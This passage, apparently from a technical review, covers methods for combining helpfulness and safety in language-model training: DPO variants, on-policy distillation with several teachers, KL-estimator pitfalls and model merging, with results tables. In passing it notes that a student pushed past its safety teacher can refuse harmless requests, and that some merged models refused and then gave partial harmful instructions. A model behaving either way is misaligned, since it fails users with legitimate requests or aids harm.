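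*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights adjustable after training. Its method, Multi-Action-Head DPO, trains one network with a separate output layer for each objective, then adds the layers' logits using weights the user chooses. Each extra layer would add about 2% to the size of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But adding logits combines the objectives token by token, so, like MOD, the method doesn't account for conflicts between objectives that arise later in a response.

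| Method | Training runs | Other models that supply scores | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | One, or three including the components | Reference, helpfulness and safety models | Pairs without labels |
| SACPO | Two, plus one for each further λ | Reference model, then helpfulness model | Labels for each quality, on any prompts |
| Constrained DPO | One for each update of λ | Reference model and a scorer for each quality | Pairs, plus new responses each round |
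| MODPO | One for each set of weights, plus any reward models | Reference model and a scorer for each other quality | Labels for one quality |
| *SafeDPO* | One | Reference model | Labelled pairs and safety indicators |
| Multi-Action-Head DPO | One for all weights | Reference model | A labelled set for each objective |

When the pairs are fixed, a team can compute the other models' log-probabilities in advance, so only the model being trained has to stay in memory. PeCAN's three extra models therefore need to score the pairs only once. Constrained DPO can't compute all its log-probabilities in advance, because each round produces new responses to score.

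### What fixed pairs leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in each pair. If the dataset in the example compares A with B and never includes C, training can bring B to 2.57 times the probability of A, as the product formula requires, but the loss doesn't depend on C. The correct result of 22% for A, 57% for B and 21% for C has the same loss as 2.8%, 7.2% and 90%. This would be true even if C were a dangerous answer instead of a refusal.

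*C2-DPO*, a 2026 paper, shows that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. At that problem's optimum, the preferred and rejected responses both tend to lose probability. The lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset, and which ones gain it depends on how the network generalises. The KL penalty in DPO's original objective would prevent this, because it averages over the model's own responses and so covers everything the model might write.

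This matters especially for a combined model, which is meant to produce responses that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the reference model gives careful partial answers 1% of the time and the joint optimum gives them 30% of the time. Only about 2% of pairs sampled from the reference model would include one. The combined model would have to learn from those pairs how to rank nearly a third of its output.

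Pairs of two unsafe answers are also a weak point, because the label shows which answer is less bad but neither is an example of a good one. Chen and colleagues' loss for controlling absolute probabilities only partly solves this problem. Applied to A and B alone, it would set them at 19% and 49%, leaving 32% for C, which is much closer to the correct result than 90%. But it estimates the overall level from the responses in the pair, so if both are equally unsafe, it leaves them at their reference probabilities, however dangerous they are.

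Huang and colleagues also reused the pairs they had tuned the components on. A component may have memorised the human labels for those pairs, so its log ratios on them can make it seem better at judging new text than it is.

Pseudo-preferences require no annotators, so a team can easily extend the training pairs to a wider range of responses. It can sample from the reference model and both component models, then pair a response from the helpfulness model with one from the safety model. This adds responses that either component is likely to generate. Responses that become likely only when the two rewards are combined will still be rare in the data until the combined model starts to generate them.

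## Training on the combined model's own outputs

Training on a fixed set of pairs can't fix problems in responses that the combined model writes but the dataset lacks. On-policy distillation avoids this because the combined model (the student) writes the responses and the component models (the teachers) score every token. The usual form has no explicit reward, but its objective is the same as that of implicit-reward training at one particular setting.

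### Distillation as implicit-reward training

On-policy distillation from a teacher π_T minimises the reverse KL divergence D_KL(π ‖ π_T). Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, reverse the sign, then add and subtract ln π_ref:

−D_KL(π ‖ π_T) = E_π[ ln π_T(y|x) − ln π(y|x) ]

= E_π[ ln( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The last line is the teacher's implicit reward minus a KL penalty, both with a coefficient of one. Multiplying it by β gives the familiar reward β ln(π_T/π_ref) with a KL coefficient of β, so distillation fixes only the ratio between reward and penalty. The optimum is the teacher itself. The reference model cancels, so any model that gives every response some probability could take its place.

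Yang and colleagues make the ratio adjustable in a method called generalized on-policy distillation (G-OPD). They multiply the reward by a weight, written w here because λ is already the safety weight:

E_π[ w ln( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The optimum is now proportional to π_ref(π_T/π_ref)^w, the formula that Liu and colleagues applied during generation. A weight between zero and one gives a model between the reference and the teacher. A weight above one moves the student past the teacher, in the direction that training moved the teacher. The reference model no longer cancels, so the choice of reference affects the result.

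If several teachers score the same response, the sum of their weighted rewards is the joint objective divided by β. Weights of 1 for helpfulness and λ for safety give PeCAN's target, so a team that has already calculated λ can reuse it unchanged.

### Going past the teacher

Yang and colleagues tested G-OPD on mathematics and code. They started from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and used reinforcement learning to train one teacher for each subject. They then distilled both teachers back into the original model for 50 steps. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests and three coding tests. Each of the last three rows describes a single student trained on both subjects.

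| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student imitating the teachers' responses | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Student with w = 1 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Student with w = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The student roughly matched its teachers at w = 1, as the theory predicts, and beat both at w = 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher to only 46.9, while a student distilled from the original mathematics teacher alone reached 48.0, so more training of the teacher doesn't explain the gain. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the two-subject student still led by 0.6 points on mathematics and 1.3 on code, though it fell slightly behind on one of the seven tests.

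In the single-teacher runs, raising the weight to 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and lowered scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose log ratios are large because of bias in the models. Responses also grew longer as the weight increased, possibly because implicit rewards favour length.

These results only weakly support using a high weight in safety training. A correct answer in mathematics stays correct however hard the student pushes towards it, but a student that pushes past its safety teacher can end up refusing harmless requests. The teachers were also trained by reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of zero, so their log ratios show which way training moved each model but have no known reward scale. The best multiplier for these ratios is therefore a poor guide to the best one for components tuned at β = 0.1.

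G-OPD also helped when the teacher was much larger than the student. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a weight of 1.25 raised the 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 42.6 to 45.3. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, using the teacher's own base model as the reference improved results further, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' correction for different bases.

### One training step

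For a helpfulness model π_r and a safety model π_g, a training step runs as follows:

1. The student generates complete responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The helpfulness, safety and reference models each read these responses and return a log-probability for every token. None of them has to generate anything.
3. At each token y_t, the training program computes A_t = ln π_r(y_t) + λ[ ln π_g(y_t) − ln π_ref(y_t) ] − ln π(y_t), where every probability depends on the prompt and the text so far.
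4. The program updates the student, making a token more likely when A_t is above average and less likely when it is below.
5. The student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the student and the reference model each give a token a probability of 0.3, the helpfulness model gives it 0.4 and the safety model gives it 0.05. With λ = 1, the signal is ln 0.4 + ln(0.05/0.3) − ln 0.3, about −1.5. The safety term lowers the signal by about 1.8, while the helpfulness model's higher probability raises it by only about 0.3, so the student will probably produce the token less often. Yang and colleagues print the signal with the opposite sign because they write it for a loss to minimise. Copying that version into code that maximises a reward would train the student away from its teachers.

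Step 3 simplifies the exact gradient, which credits each token with the sum of the signals from that token to the end of the response, since an early choice affects everything that follows. Yang and colleagues derive this sum but, following earlier work, keep only the current token's term. With one teacher and w = 1, the optimum stays the same, because a student that matches the teacher at every token also matches it over whole responses.

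With several teachers, the shortcut changes the target from the whole-response product to the token-level product, which has the weakness described for MOD. In the earlier example, two components agree on everything after "I can't" and conflict after "Sure". Once the student has written "Sure", its weighted KL divergence from the two components can't fall below −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The full sum counts this divergence against "Sure" and gives "I can't" the correct 62.5%, while the shortcut leaves both openings at 50%. A team combining helpfulness and safety therefore has a reason to include the signals from later tokens, although summing them makes the updates noisier.

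### Scoring one token or the whole vocabulary

The loop above scores only the token that the student happened to choose. The alternative is to compare the student with its teacher on every token that could have come next. For one teacher, the loss at each position is then

Σ_v π(v) ln( π(v) / π_T(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. If the responses are held fixed, both methods have the same average gradient, but the full sum removes the noise from sampling one token.

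Suppose the student opens with a refusal 2% of the time on a dangerous prompt, and the safety teacher does so 90% of the time. If training compares the two models only on sampled tokens, only one response in 50 directly shows that the refusal should be more likely. The other 49 lower the probability of the opening they used, without indicating which token should replace it. Comparing the models over the full vocabulary includes the refusal in the comparison for every response.

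The full sum still weights each token by the student's own probability for it. If the student opens with a refusal once in a million responses, training barely pushes it towards refusing, and sampling more responses barely helps. Supervised training on some of the teachers' responses before distillation gives the student a better starting point.

Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a full-vocabulary system for a model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. At each position, the teacher sends its hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the token probabilities. This list is much shorter than the full list of probabilities, which would overload the network between machines. The training machine then rebuilds the probabilities in blocks. According to Reflection AI, this took about as long as scoring sampled tokens.

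The student's responses came from top-p sampling at 0.99, but the loss still covered the full vocabulary. If the teacher's unlikely tokens had also been cut off, the teacher could have assigned zero probability to a token the student might generate, which would have made the reverse KL divergence infinite.

To apply the full-vocabulary loss to a helpfulness model and a safety model together, a team can raise each model's token probabilities to PeCAN's exponents, multiply the results, and divide by their total over the vocabulary. This total takes little compute because it covers thousands of tokens rather than every possible response. But when the loss treats the preceding text as fixed, as Reflection AI's does, the target is again the token-level product.

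### How a correct KL estimate can give a wrong gradient

A program that scores sampled tokens has to estimate a KL divergence from them, and an estimate with the right average can still train the model in the wrong direction. Let r be the other model's probability for the sampled token divided by the student's. Three common estimates are

K1 = −ln r

K2 = ½ (ln r)²

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

K1 and K3 both average to the exact KL divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, which makes it popular.

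Training code can use these estimates in the reward or in the loss. If an estimate is in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed score and multiplies it by the gradient of the token's log-probability. If it is in the loss, the code differentiates the estimate itself. The true gradient is the sum of these two parts, so using only one is correct on average only when the other averages to zero.

The table shows the difference in an invented case with two possible tokens. The student gives each token a probability of 50%, and the other model gives them 90% and 10%. The correct gradient for the first token's logit is −0.55. Because it is negative, minimising the divergence raises that token's probability. The last column gives the results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

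| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.55 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | −0.55 | Not tested |
| K3 in the reward | −0.15 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | −0.40 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no average effect because the other model's log-probability doesn't depend on the student, and the gradient of the student's own log-probability averages to zero. K3 in the reward can drive the student further from the other model, which may help to explain the collapses. For example, if the student gives the first token 10% instead of 50%, the correct gradient is about −0.40, but K3 in the reward gives about +0.40.

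Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a KL divergence penalty. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward beat using K3 in the loss for both models. Qwen's relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, which were outside the training subject. Llama's were 16% and 4%.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability with K3, which Shah and colleagues found stable in the loss. The paper studied language models that produce text by repeatedly refining it, and estimated the divergence for a whole sequence. The results probably differ because K3 contains the ratio r itself, which can be enormous for a whole sequence. K2 avoids K3's exponential growth and has the correct gradient when used as a loss on fresh samples. *Future-KL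 Regularized GRPO* proposes training with K2's gradient while reporting K3's value, which provides an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence for monitoring.

The choice matters more in distillation, where the KL divergence supplies the entire training signal. If a programmer averaged ln π − ln π_T over sampled tokens and let the software differentiate the result, this would put K1 in the loss, and the student's gradient would be only noise.

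Putting K3 in the loss works with one teacher, but it minimises forward KL at each token. With a separate K3 loss for each of several teachers, the optimum is therefore the average of their probabilities instead of the product. In the three-response example, this leaves the unsafe answer as the most probable one.

### Scoring together or routing

Many systems described as multi-teacher distillation use routing, which sends each prompt to only one teacher, chosen by the prompt's subject. PeCAN's objective instead matches joint scoring, in which every teacher scores the same response.

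Routing each prompt to one teacher means that each response needs a pass through only that teacher, and that the teachers can't give opposing signals on the same prompt. The team also doesn't have to set exponents or put the teachers' log ratios on a common scale. Routing suits subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a second teacher has little to add.

A request that calls for both helpfulness and safety fits routing badly. For each prompt, the optimum is the assigned teacher's own distribution, with all its faults. The three-response example shows the cost:

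| Design | Unsafe answer | Safe and helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness teacher only | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Safety teacher only | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Random teacher for each response | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Both teachers, λ = 1 | 22% | 57% | 21% |

The third row is an intermediate design in which a coin toss picks the teacher for each response. Over many responses to a prompt, the student minimises half of one KL divergence plus half of the other, and the optimum is the geometric mean of the two teachers. Random routing therefore combines the teachers, although only one scores each response. The routing probabilities act as weights that sum to one, so this design can't reproduce PeCAN's weights of 1 and λ.

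In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether conflict between teachers was the main difficulty in multi-teacher distillation. Their student had 3 billion parameters, with one teacher each for mathematics, code and following instructions. When all three teachers scored the same tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability for each token averaged 0.126 and exceeded 1 for only 0.62% of tokens.

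They also replaced the routed teacher's score with the average of all three wherever the gap was at most 1. This lowered the overall result by 0.83 points, probably because it diluted an expert's score with those of two non-experts. A helpfulness model and a safety model can both be relevant to the same request, so the result is weak evidence against scoring with both. The small gaps may not carry over to such a pair either, since none of the three teachers had learned to refuse.

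### Routing in a large model: Beam

Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model that uses about 23 billion parameters for each token. Reflection AI trained two teachers from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher learned reasoning, coding and tool use, and the alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpful conversation.

The student started from that checkpoint too. Reflection AI first trained it on example responses, including some from both teachers, and then distilled with the full-vocabulary reverse KL loss. In each step the student wrote eight responses to each of 512 tasks. Supervised training alone did not recover both teachers' abilities. The routing depended on the type of task:

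| Task | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, code and search | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following and long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, factual calibration, identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

The merged student came close to its teachers on most tests and beat them on several. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 67.1 against the agentic teacher's 62.2, but on DeepSWE it scored 40.2 against 43.4. On IFBench, which measures instruction following, it scored 79.3 against the alignment teacher's 77.3. None of these comparisons measures safety. In Reflection AI's headline safety figures, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Without the alignment teacher's results on the same requests, these figures can't be used to tell whether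 merging made the model safer or less safe.

Beam is also a poor test of combining a helpfulness model with a safety model, because Reflection AI put both qualities in one teacher. Training that teacher settled the trade-off between them, and distillation only had to copy the result. The remaining risk is in coding requests that are also dangerous. The alignment teacher never scored coding tasks, so the student's response to these requests depends on how well it generalises from the safety prompts.

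Reflection AI looked for a related failure it calls "split-braining", in which the student acts like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the prompt. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational requests and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. However, the models sometimes did not respond to small changes, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues to show behaviour associated with the alignment teacher. For safety, this is more worrying than a loss of reasoning ability would be, because a harmful request may look like an ordinary technical task.

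### Why short answers lose out

A student can learn unequally from its teachers even when every prompt goes to the right one. Gao and colleagues compared their student with three specialists, each tested only on its own subject. The specialists averaged 32.35, and the shared starting model averaged 25.67. Ordinary multi-teacher distillation raised the average to 28.05, which closed 35.6% of that gap. The largest shortfall was in instruction following, where the student scored 6.16 points below one distilled from the instruction-following teacher alone. The shortfall in mathematics was 1.89 points.

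The main cause was response length. Instruction-following answers averaged 409 tokens, while mathematics and code answers averaged about 10,500. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, and the loss weighted every token equally.

Safety training could face the same problem because refusals are short. If half the responses are 20-token refusals and half are 500-token answers, the refusals supply under 4% of the training signal by token count. Beam's loss also averages over all tokens. With joint scoring, the safety teacher scores the long answers too, so it keeps some influence over training, but the refusals still contribute little.

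Gao and colleagues found two further causes. As the student approached its teachers at different speeds, the size of the signal shrank unevenly across subjects. And when the program made several updates from one batch, the later updates still used the student's old probabilities. Their method, Open-MOPD, has a remedy for each cause:

- It weights each subject's loss so that all three have an equal share of the tokens. Each instruction-following token then counts about 33 times as much as in the ordinary loss.
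- It gives more weight to subjects where the student is still far from its teacher.
- It recalculates the student's probabilities before each update and reuses the teachers' stored ones, at no measurable cost in time.

The second remedy works only when subjects with a larger remaining gap get more weight. When Gao and colleagues instead gave more weight to subjects with a smaller gap, training kept emphasising what the student had already learned and collapsed at step 74.

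| Method | Updates per batch | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 1 | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Equal token shares | 1 | 20.55 | 19.57 | 47.53 | 29.22 |
| Equal shares and gap weights | 1 | 21.00 | 19.31 | 49.50 | 29.94 |
| Ordinary distillation | 4 | 21.62 | 19.72 | 46.49 | 29.28 |
| Equal shares and gap weights | 4 | 23.05 | 21.07 | 47.16 | 30.43 |
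| All three remedies | 4 | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

Gao and colleagues report that Open-MOPD raised the recovered improvement from 35.6% to 83.4%. But Open-MOPD also used four updates per batch instead of one, and a batch four times as large. Ordinary distillation with these settings recovers 54%, so the three remedies account for the rise from 54% to 83.4%, or 1.96 points.

The separate effect of each remedy is less certain. The first two remedies helped only instruction following with one update per batch, but helped mainly mathematics and code with four. In the single-update runs, the gap weights also gave code the largest share of the training signal, yet the code score fell slightly while instruction following improved. Equal token shares have the clearest support because the imbalance is easy to measure and the gain appeared where correcting it was expected to help.

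Large developers also use multi-teacher distillation. Gao and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, with more than ten teachers, and Kimi K3, with nine. A team combining a helpfulness model and a safety model can reuse the training setup from such systems, but it should check whether both teachers score the same responses before treating the systems' results as evidence for the joint objective.

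## Averaging the weights as an approximation

On-policy distillation needs many rounds of generating, scoring and updating. If the component models share a reference model, a team can skip these rounds and instead add up the changes that tuning made to each model's weights, a method called model merging. To a first approximation, adding the weight changes also adds the implicit rewards, so the merged model roughly solves the joint objective.

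### Why the implicit rewards add up

Let θ_ref be the reference model's weights and θ_i the weights of component i. The difference τ_i = θ_i − θ_ref is the component's task vector. A merged model has the weights

θ_merged = θ_ref + Σ_i w_i τ_i

For each response, let G(x, y) be the gradient of ln π_ref(y|x), a list of how fast the log-probability changes with each weight. If tuning changes the weights by a small amount τ, the log-probability changes by about G(x, y) · τ, which multiplies each rate by the change in that weight and adds up the results. Component i's log ratio is therefore ℓ_i ≈ G · τ_i, and the merged model's is

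ln( π_merged(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ≈ G · Σ_i w_i τ_i = Σ_i w_i (G · τ_i) ≈ Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(x, y)

This is the product formula in logarithms. To approximate PeCAN's optimum, a team would give the helpfulness task vector a coefficient of 1 and the safety task vector a coefficient of λ, with the usual correction if the KL coefficients differ. When the coefficients sum to one, θ_ref cancels and the merge is a weighted average of the components' weights, which approximates multiplying their probabilities rather than averaging them.

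The approximation holds only for small weight changes because the terms it drops grow with the square of the change. Suppose a logit is the product of two weights, both 1 in the reference model. Helpfulness tuning raises the first to 1.1 and safety tuning raises the second to 1.1, so each adds 0.1 to the logit. With both changes, the merged model's logit is 1.21, a gain of 0.21, while the separate gains add up to 0.20. If each run had doubled its weight, the merged logit would be 4, a gain of 3 instead of 2.

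The result also requires every component to start from the same model, because G must describe the same network for all of them. The product formula's correction for components with different bases therefore doesn't apply to weight changes.

The terms that weight averaging drops include the difference between taking the product token by token and taking it over whole responses. A merged model therefore can't be relied on to avoid openings that lead to conflict between the component models later in the response.

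Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) show in *PoEM* that overlap in weights is a poor guide to overlap in behaviour, so task vectors that barely overlap may still be unsafe to merge. They tuned 20 copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on different rewards. The weight changes were nearly perpendicular, yet the log ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. The log ratios are therefore a better place to look for shared preferences than the weights.

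### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) had already merged models tuned for different rewards. They used reinforcement learning to tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on each reward, then averaged the weights in varying proportions. They hypothesized that a merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the separate models' scores, weighted in the same proportions. They proved an approximate version for a simplified case that applies when the models' weights stay close together, and noted that the hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

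The experiments supported the hypothesis. On summaries, the averages gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as reinforcement learning on weighted sums of the rewards, which needs a new run for each weighting. The area between the trade-off curve and an ideal point, where lower is better, was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for reinforcement learning on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. For the conversational assistant, however, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so they conflicted less than helpfulness and safety can.

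The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of average for a helpful and a harmless model, with the proportions setting the trade-off. The weights in such an average sum to 1, but the coefficients in PeCAN's target sum to 1 + λ, so the average can't reach that target unless λ is zero.

### Merging as a first step of distillation

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, arrive at merging from the distillation objective. They use the routed form, in which a share p_i of the prompts goes to teacher i. The KL divergence from the student to teacher i is zero when their weights are equal. Since it can't go below zero, its slope there is also zero, and the first term that remains is quadratic:

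J(θ) ≈ ½ Σ_i p_i (θ − θ_i)ᵀ F_i (θ − θ_i)

F_i is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter teacher i's probabilities on its own domain. Setting the slope of J to zero gives

θ = ( Σ_i p_i F_i )⁻¹ Σ_i p_i F_i θ_i

This is Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2022 for other reasons. It averages the teachers' weights, counting a teacher more heavily for the weights that its outputs are more sensitive to. For example, if two teachers have equal shares and their sensitivities to a given weight are 9 and 1, the merged value lies 90% of the way from the second teacher's value to the first's.

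The same expansion works for joint scoring. If all the components score the same prompts and stay close to the reference model, their Fisher matrices are nearly equal and cancel. Including the objective's (1 − W) D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) term then gives θ_ref + Σ_i w_i τ_i, which matches the first-order result.

For a model with 3 billion weights, each Fisher matrix would have about 10^19 entries. Liu and colleagues avoid computing it by considering only sums of task vectors, which leaves one coefficient to find per teacher:

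1. Each specialist answers unlabelled prompts from its own domain.
2. The reference model and all the specialists score every response, which gives each specialist's log ratio ℓ_i.
3. For each domain d, the residual is the average of ( Σ_i w_i ℓ_i − ℓ_d )² over the responses of that domain's specialist. It measures how far the combined reward is from the reward of the specialist that the merge should reproduce there.
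4. A solver finds the coefficients that make the largest residual as small as possible.

Minimising the worst residual avoids choosing the shares p_i. The problem is convex, and solving it took under 10 milliseconds. Scoring 6,144 responses took under 2 GPU-hours, compared with 144 for the distilled student.

The main test used SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and the mathematics, code and instruction-following specialists from Gao and colleagues' Open-MOPD work. The solver returned coefficients of 0.597, 0.620 and 0.800.

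| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.49 | 17.05 | 42.52 | 25.35 |
| Equal average of the specialists | 20.81 | 19.15 | 44.77 | 28.24 |
| Student distilled for 600 steps | 24.53 | 21.18 | 47.12 | 30.93 |
| Residual-based merge | 23.86 | 24.09 | 49.60 | 32.52 |
| Merge after one gated step | 23.93 | 24.63 | 50.52 | 33.03 |
| Each specialist on its own domain | 27.24 | 26.27 | 53.52 | 35.68 |

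Liu and colleagues re-evaluated every model under their own protocol, so these scores are not comparable with those Gao and colleagues reported. The merge beat the distilled student by 1.59 points without any training and closed about 69% of the gap between the reference model and the specialists.

This result depends on how the residuals are scaled. Four versions of the calculation that used the raw residuals averaged between 31.19 and 32.52. Four that first divided each residual by the size of its specialist's log ratios averaged between 28.99 and 30.86, all below the distilled student's score. The Fisher solution with equal shares, which follows most directly from the theory, scored 31.90. The equivalence therefore supports merging in general, but it doesn't fully explain the best score.

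On Qwen3-4B, with Yang and colleagues' mathematics and code teachers, the merge averaged 53.34 over seven tests. Ordinary distillation scored 52.46, and distillation with a reward weight of 1.25 scored 53.79. The paper's "equal-weight average" baseline looks unreliable. For fully trained teachers, it reportedly scored only 41.72, while coefficients of 0.511 and 0.505 gave 57.35. If the equal-weight average gave each teacher a coefficient of 0.5, a change of about 0.01 is unlikely to explain a 16-point difference.

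Both tests used specialists only in reasoning and instruction following, so the method hasn't been tested on safety. It may transfer poorly, because the residual calculation assumes that each specialist has its own prompts, whereas helpfulness and safety apply to the same prompts. If the two log ratios were equally large and uncorrelated on the same responses, the solver would return one half for each, regardless of the safety margin the team had set. A team that has already calculated λ should use it in the merge.

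### Testing whether the approximation holds

The first-order result predicts the merged model's log ratio for every token, so a team can check it without labels. Liu and colleagues run a linear regression of the merged model's log ratio on the weighted sum of the components' log ratios. They use 1 − R², the share of the variation the regression leaves unexplained, as the test statistic and accept values up to 0.10.

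They ran the regression on merges that gave all three task vectors the same coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.75, R² was 0.935 over 38 million tokens. With a coefficient of 1.5, R² fell to 0.557, and the model's average score fell to 22.48, below the reference model's. The regression therefore detected a badly damaged merge without a benchmark.

The regression can still miss two problems that matter for safety. It fits its own slope, so a merged model with only half the intended shift, where every log ratio was half the predicted size, would still fit perfectly. A team should therefore check that the slope is close to one. The regression also pools all the tokens, so large log ratios dominate it. The average squared log ratio was 2.40 for the instruction-following specialist and 0.18 for the mathematics specialist, so a poor fit on mathematics would hardly show. For a safety model, the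 team should run a separate regression on dangerous prompts.

Liu and colleagues also use the linearity test to limit further training. After merging, they divide each domain's residual by the average squared log ratio of its specialist, which gives 0.128 for mathematics, 0.052 for code and 0.015 for instructions. The largest gap between these values separates mathematics from the other two, so they train a copy of the merge on mathematics alone. They then add one eighth of the resulting weight change to the merge, the largest fraction they tried that passed the test.

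This gated step raised the average from 32.52 to 33.03, but the mathematics score rose by only 0.07 points. Nearly all the improvement came from code and instruction following, which the step did not train. Larger fractions of the same change gave averages of 32.01, 32.32, 31.15 and 31.80. Because these scores vary so irregularly, a gain of 0.51 points is weak evidence that the gate works.

The evidence against starting ordinary joint training from this merge is more consistent. Liu and colleagues trained it with five distillation objectives for up to 50 steps, and every checkpoint they list had a lower average score than the untrained merge. At the last checkpoints, code scores were 1.1 to 2.9 points lower.

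### When a merge is only the starting point

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, found that distillation after merging can help a great deal, but that a merge's initial score poorly predicts how much. In a test with a medical and an instruction-following teacher, they measured recovery, which is 0 for the reference model and 100 for the teachers. The merge with coefficients of 0.4 for medicine and 0.6 for instructions had the highest recovery before distillation, 86.7, but reached only 91.3 afterwards. The merge with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 had the lowest initial recovery, 68.9, but reached 105.4 after distillation, the highest of the final models.

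The student's starting point matters because it determines which partial responses the teachers score. Kim and colleagues had teachers finish responses that a student had begun. The teachers did better when they continued from a merged student than from a student first trained on the teachers' example answers, even where the merged student scored no higher by itself.

Their method, Iterative Merging, adjusts the coefficients during distillation. It starts from an equal average of the teachers and pauses every 25 updates to measure recovery on validation prompts. For each teacher whose recovery is at or below a threshold, it adds 0.3 times that teacher's task vector to the student, then resumes distillation. The main test used five teachers and 100 updates. The medical, legal and tool-use teachers came from supervised training, and the other two came from reinforcement learning. The domain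 scores below are for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Finance | Instructions | Tool use | Recovery, 4B | Recovery, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.5 | 61.8 | 59.1 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distillation from the reference | 69.1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 56.9 | 7.9 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Distillation from an equal average | 72.7 | 67.6 | 74.7 | 53.6 | 11.4 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
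| Distillation after supervised training | 73.9 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 53.4 | 31.6 | 59.0 | 46.5 |
| Iterative Merging | 76.6 | 70.9 | 74.0 | 57.8 | 69.3 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
| Teachers | 80.7 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 59.4 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |

In the 4-billion-parameter run, the coefficients added up to 1.1 for tool use, 0.5 each for medicine, law and instructions, and 0.2 for finance. Their total is 2.8, whereas the coefficients of an average sum to 1. Liu and colleagues' three coefficients also exceed this, summing to about 2. One reason to use a total above 1 is that uncorrelated log ratios partly cancel when averaged, as Hamidieh and colleagues point out. The average of five equally strong, uncorrelated log ratios is about 45% as strong as each one. For a helpfulness model and a safety model, the safety margin should still determine the total.

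Timing also mattered. Adding the same total coefficients before distillation gave a recovery of 79.0, and adding them all afterwards gave 23.3.

Tool use accounts for more than half of Iterative Merging's lead over distillation from an equal average, and the tool-use test had only 114 tasks. *P2-MOPD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison without tool use, with three training runs per method. At 4 billion parameters, Iterative Merging averaged 88.0 and distillation from an equal average 83.1. At 1.7 billion, Iterative Merging averaged only 67.8, against 80.9 for distillation, and its runs ranged from 59.0 to 77.4 depending on which domains the rule selected. The evidence therefore supports merging before distillation more strongly than it supports Iterative Merging's schedule.

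Wang and colleagues also trained the merge coefficients by distillation while keeping the other weights fixed. Recovery reached only 53.0 and 49.3 at the two sizes, compared with 94.9 and 94.7 when they trained both together. The coefficients they found could not replace training the weights, whereas Liu and colleagues' merge beat a distilled student. The difference may come from the teachers. Liu and colleagues' specialists all came from reinforcement learning, while some of Wang and colleagues' teachers came from supervised training, which may have moved their weights too far for the first-order result to hold.

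### Merge only, or merge and train

The little evidence on safety suggests that a merge should not be judged by its average scores. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models back towards their bases, and their scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell towards the base models' level. A coefficient of one half on a safety task vector likewise moves the safety model halfway back to the reference. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes models, made by plain merging with a safety model, that first refused a harmful request and then gave partial instructions for it.

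The linearity test shows whether a merged model is close enough to the product formula to use instead of training. The team should run the test at the intended coefficients, separately on ordinary and dangerous prompts. The team should also sample responses from the merged model, average their safety log ratios and add d. The result is the safety gain, which should be compared with the margin.

| Finding | What to do |
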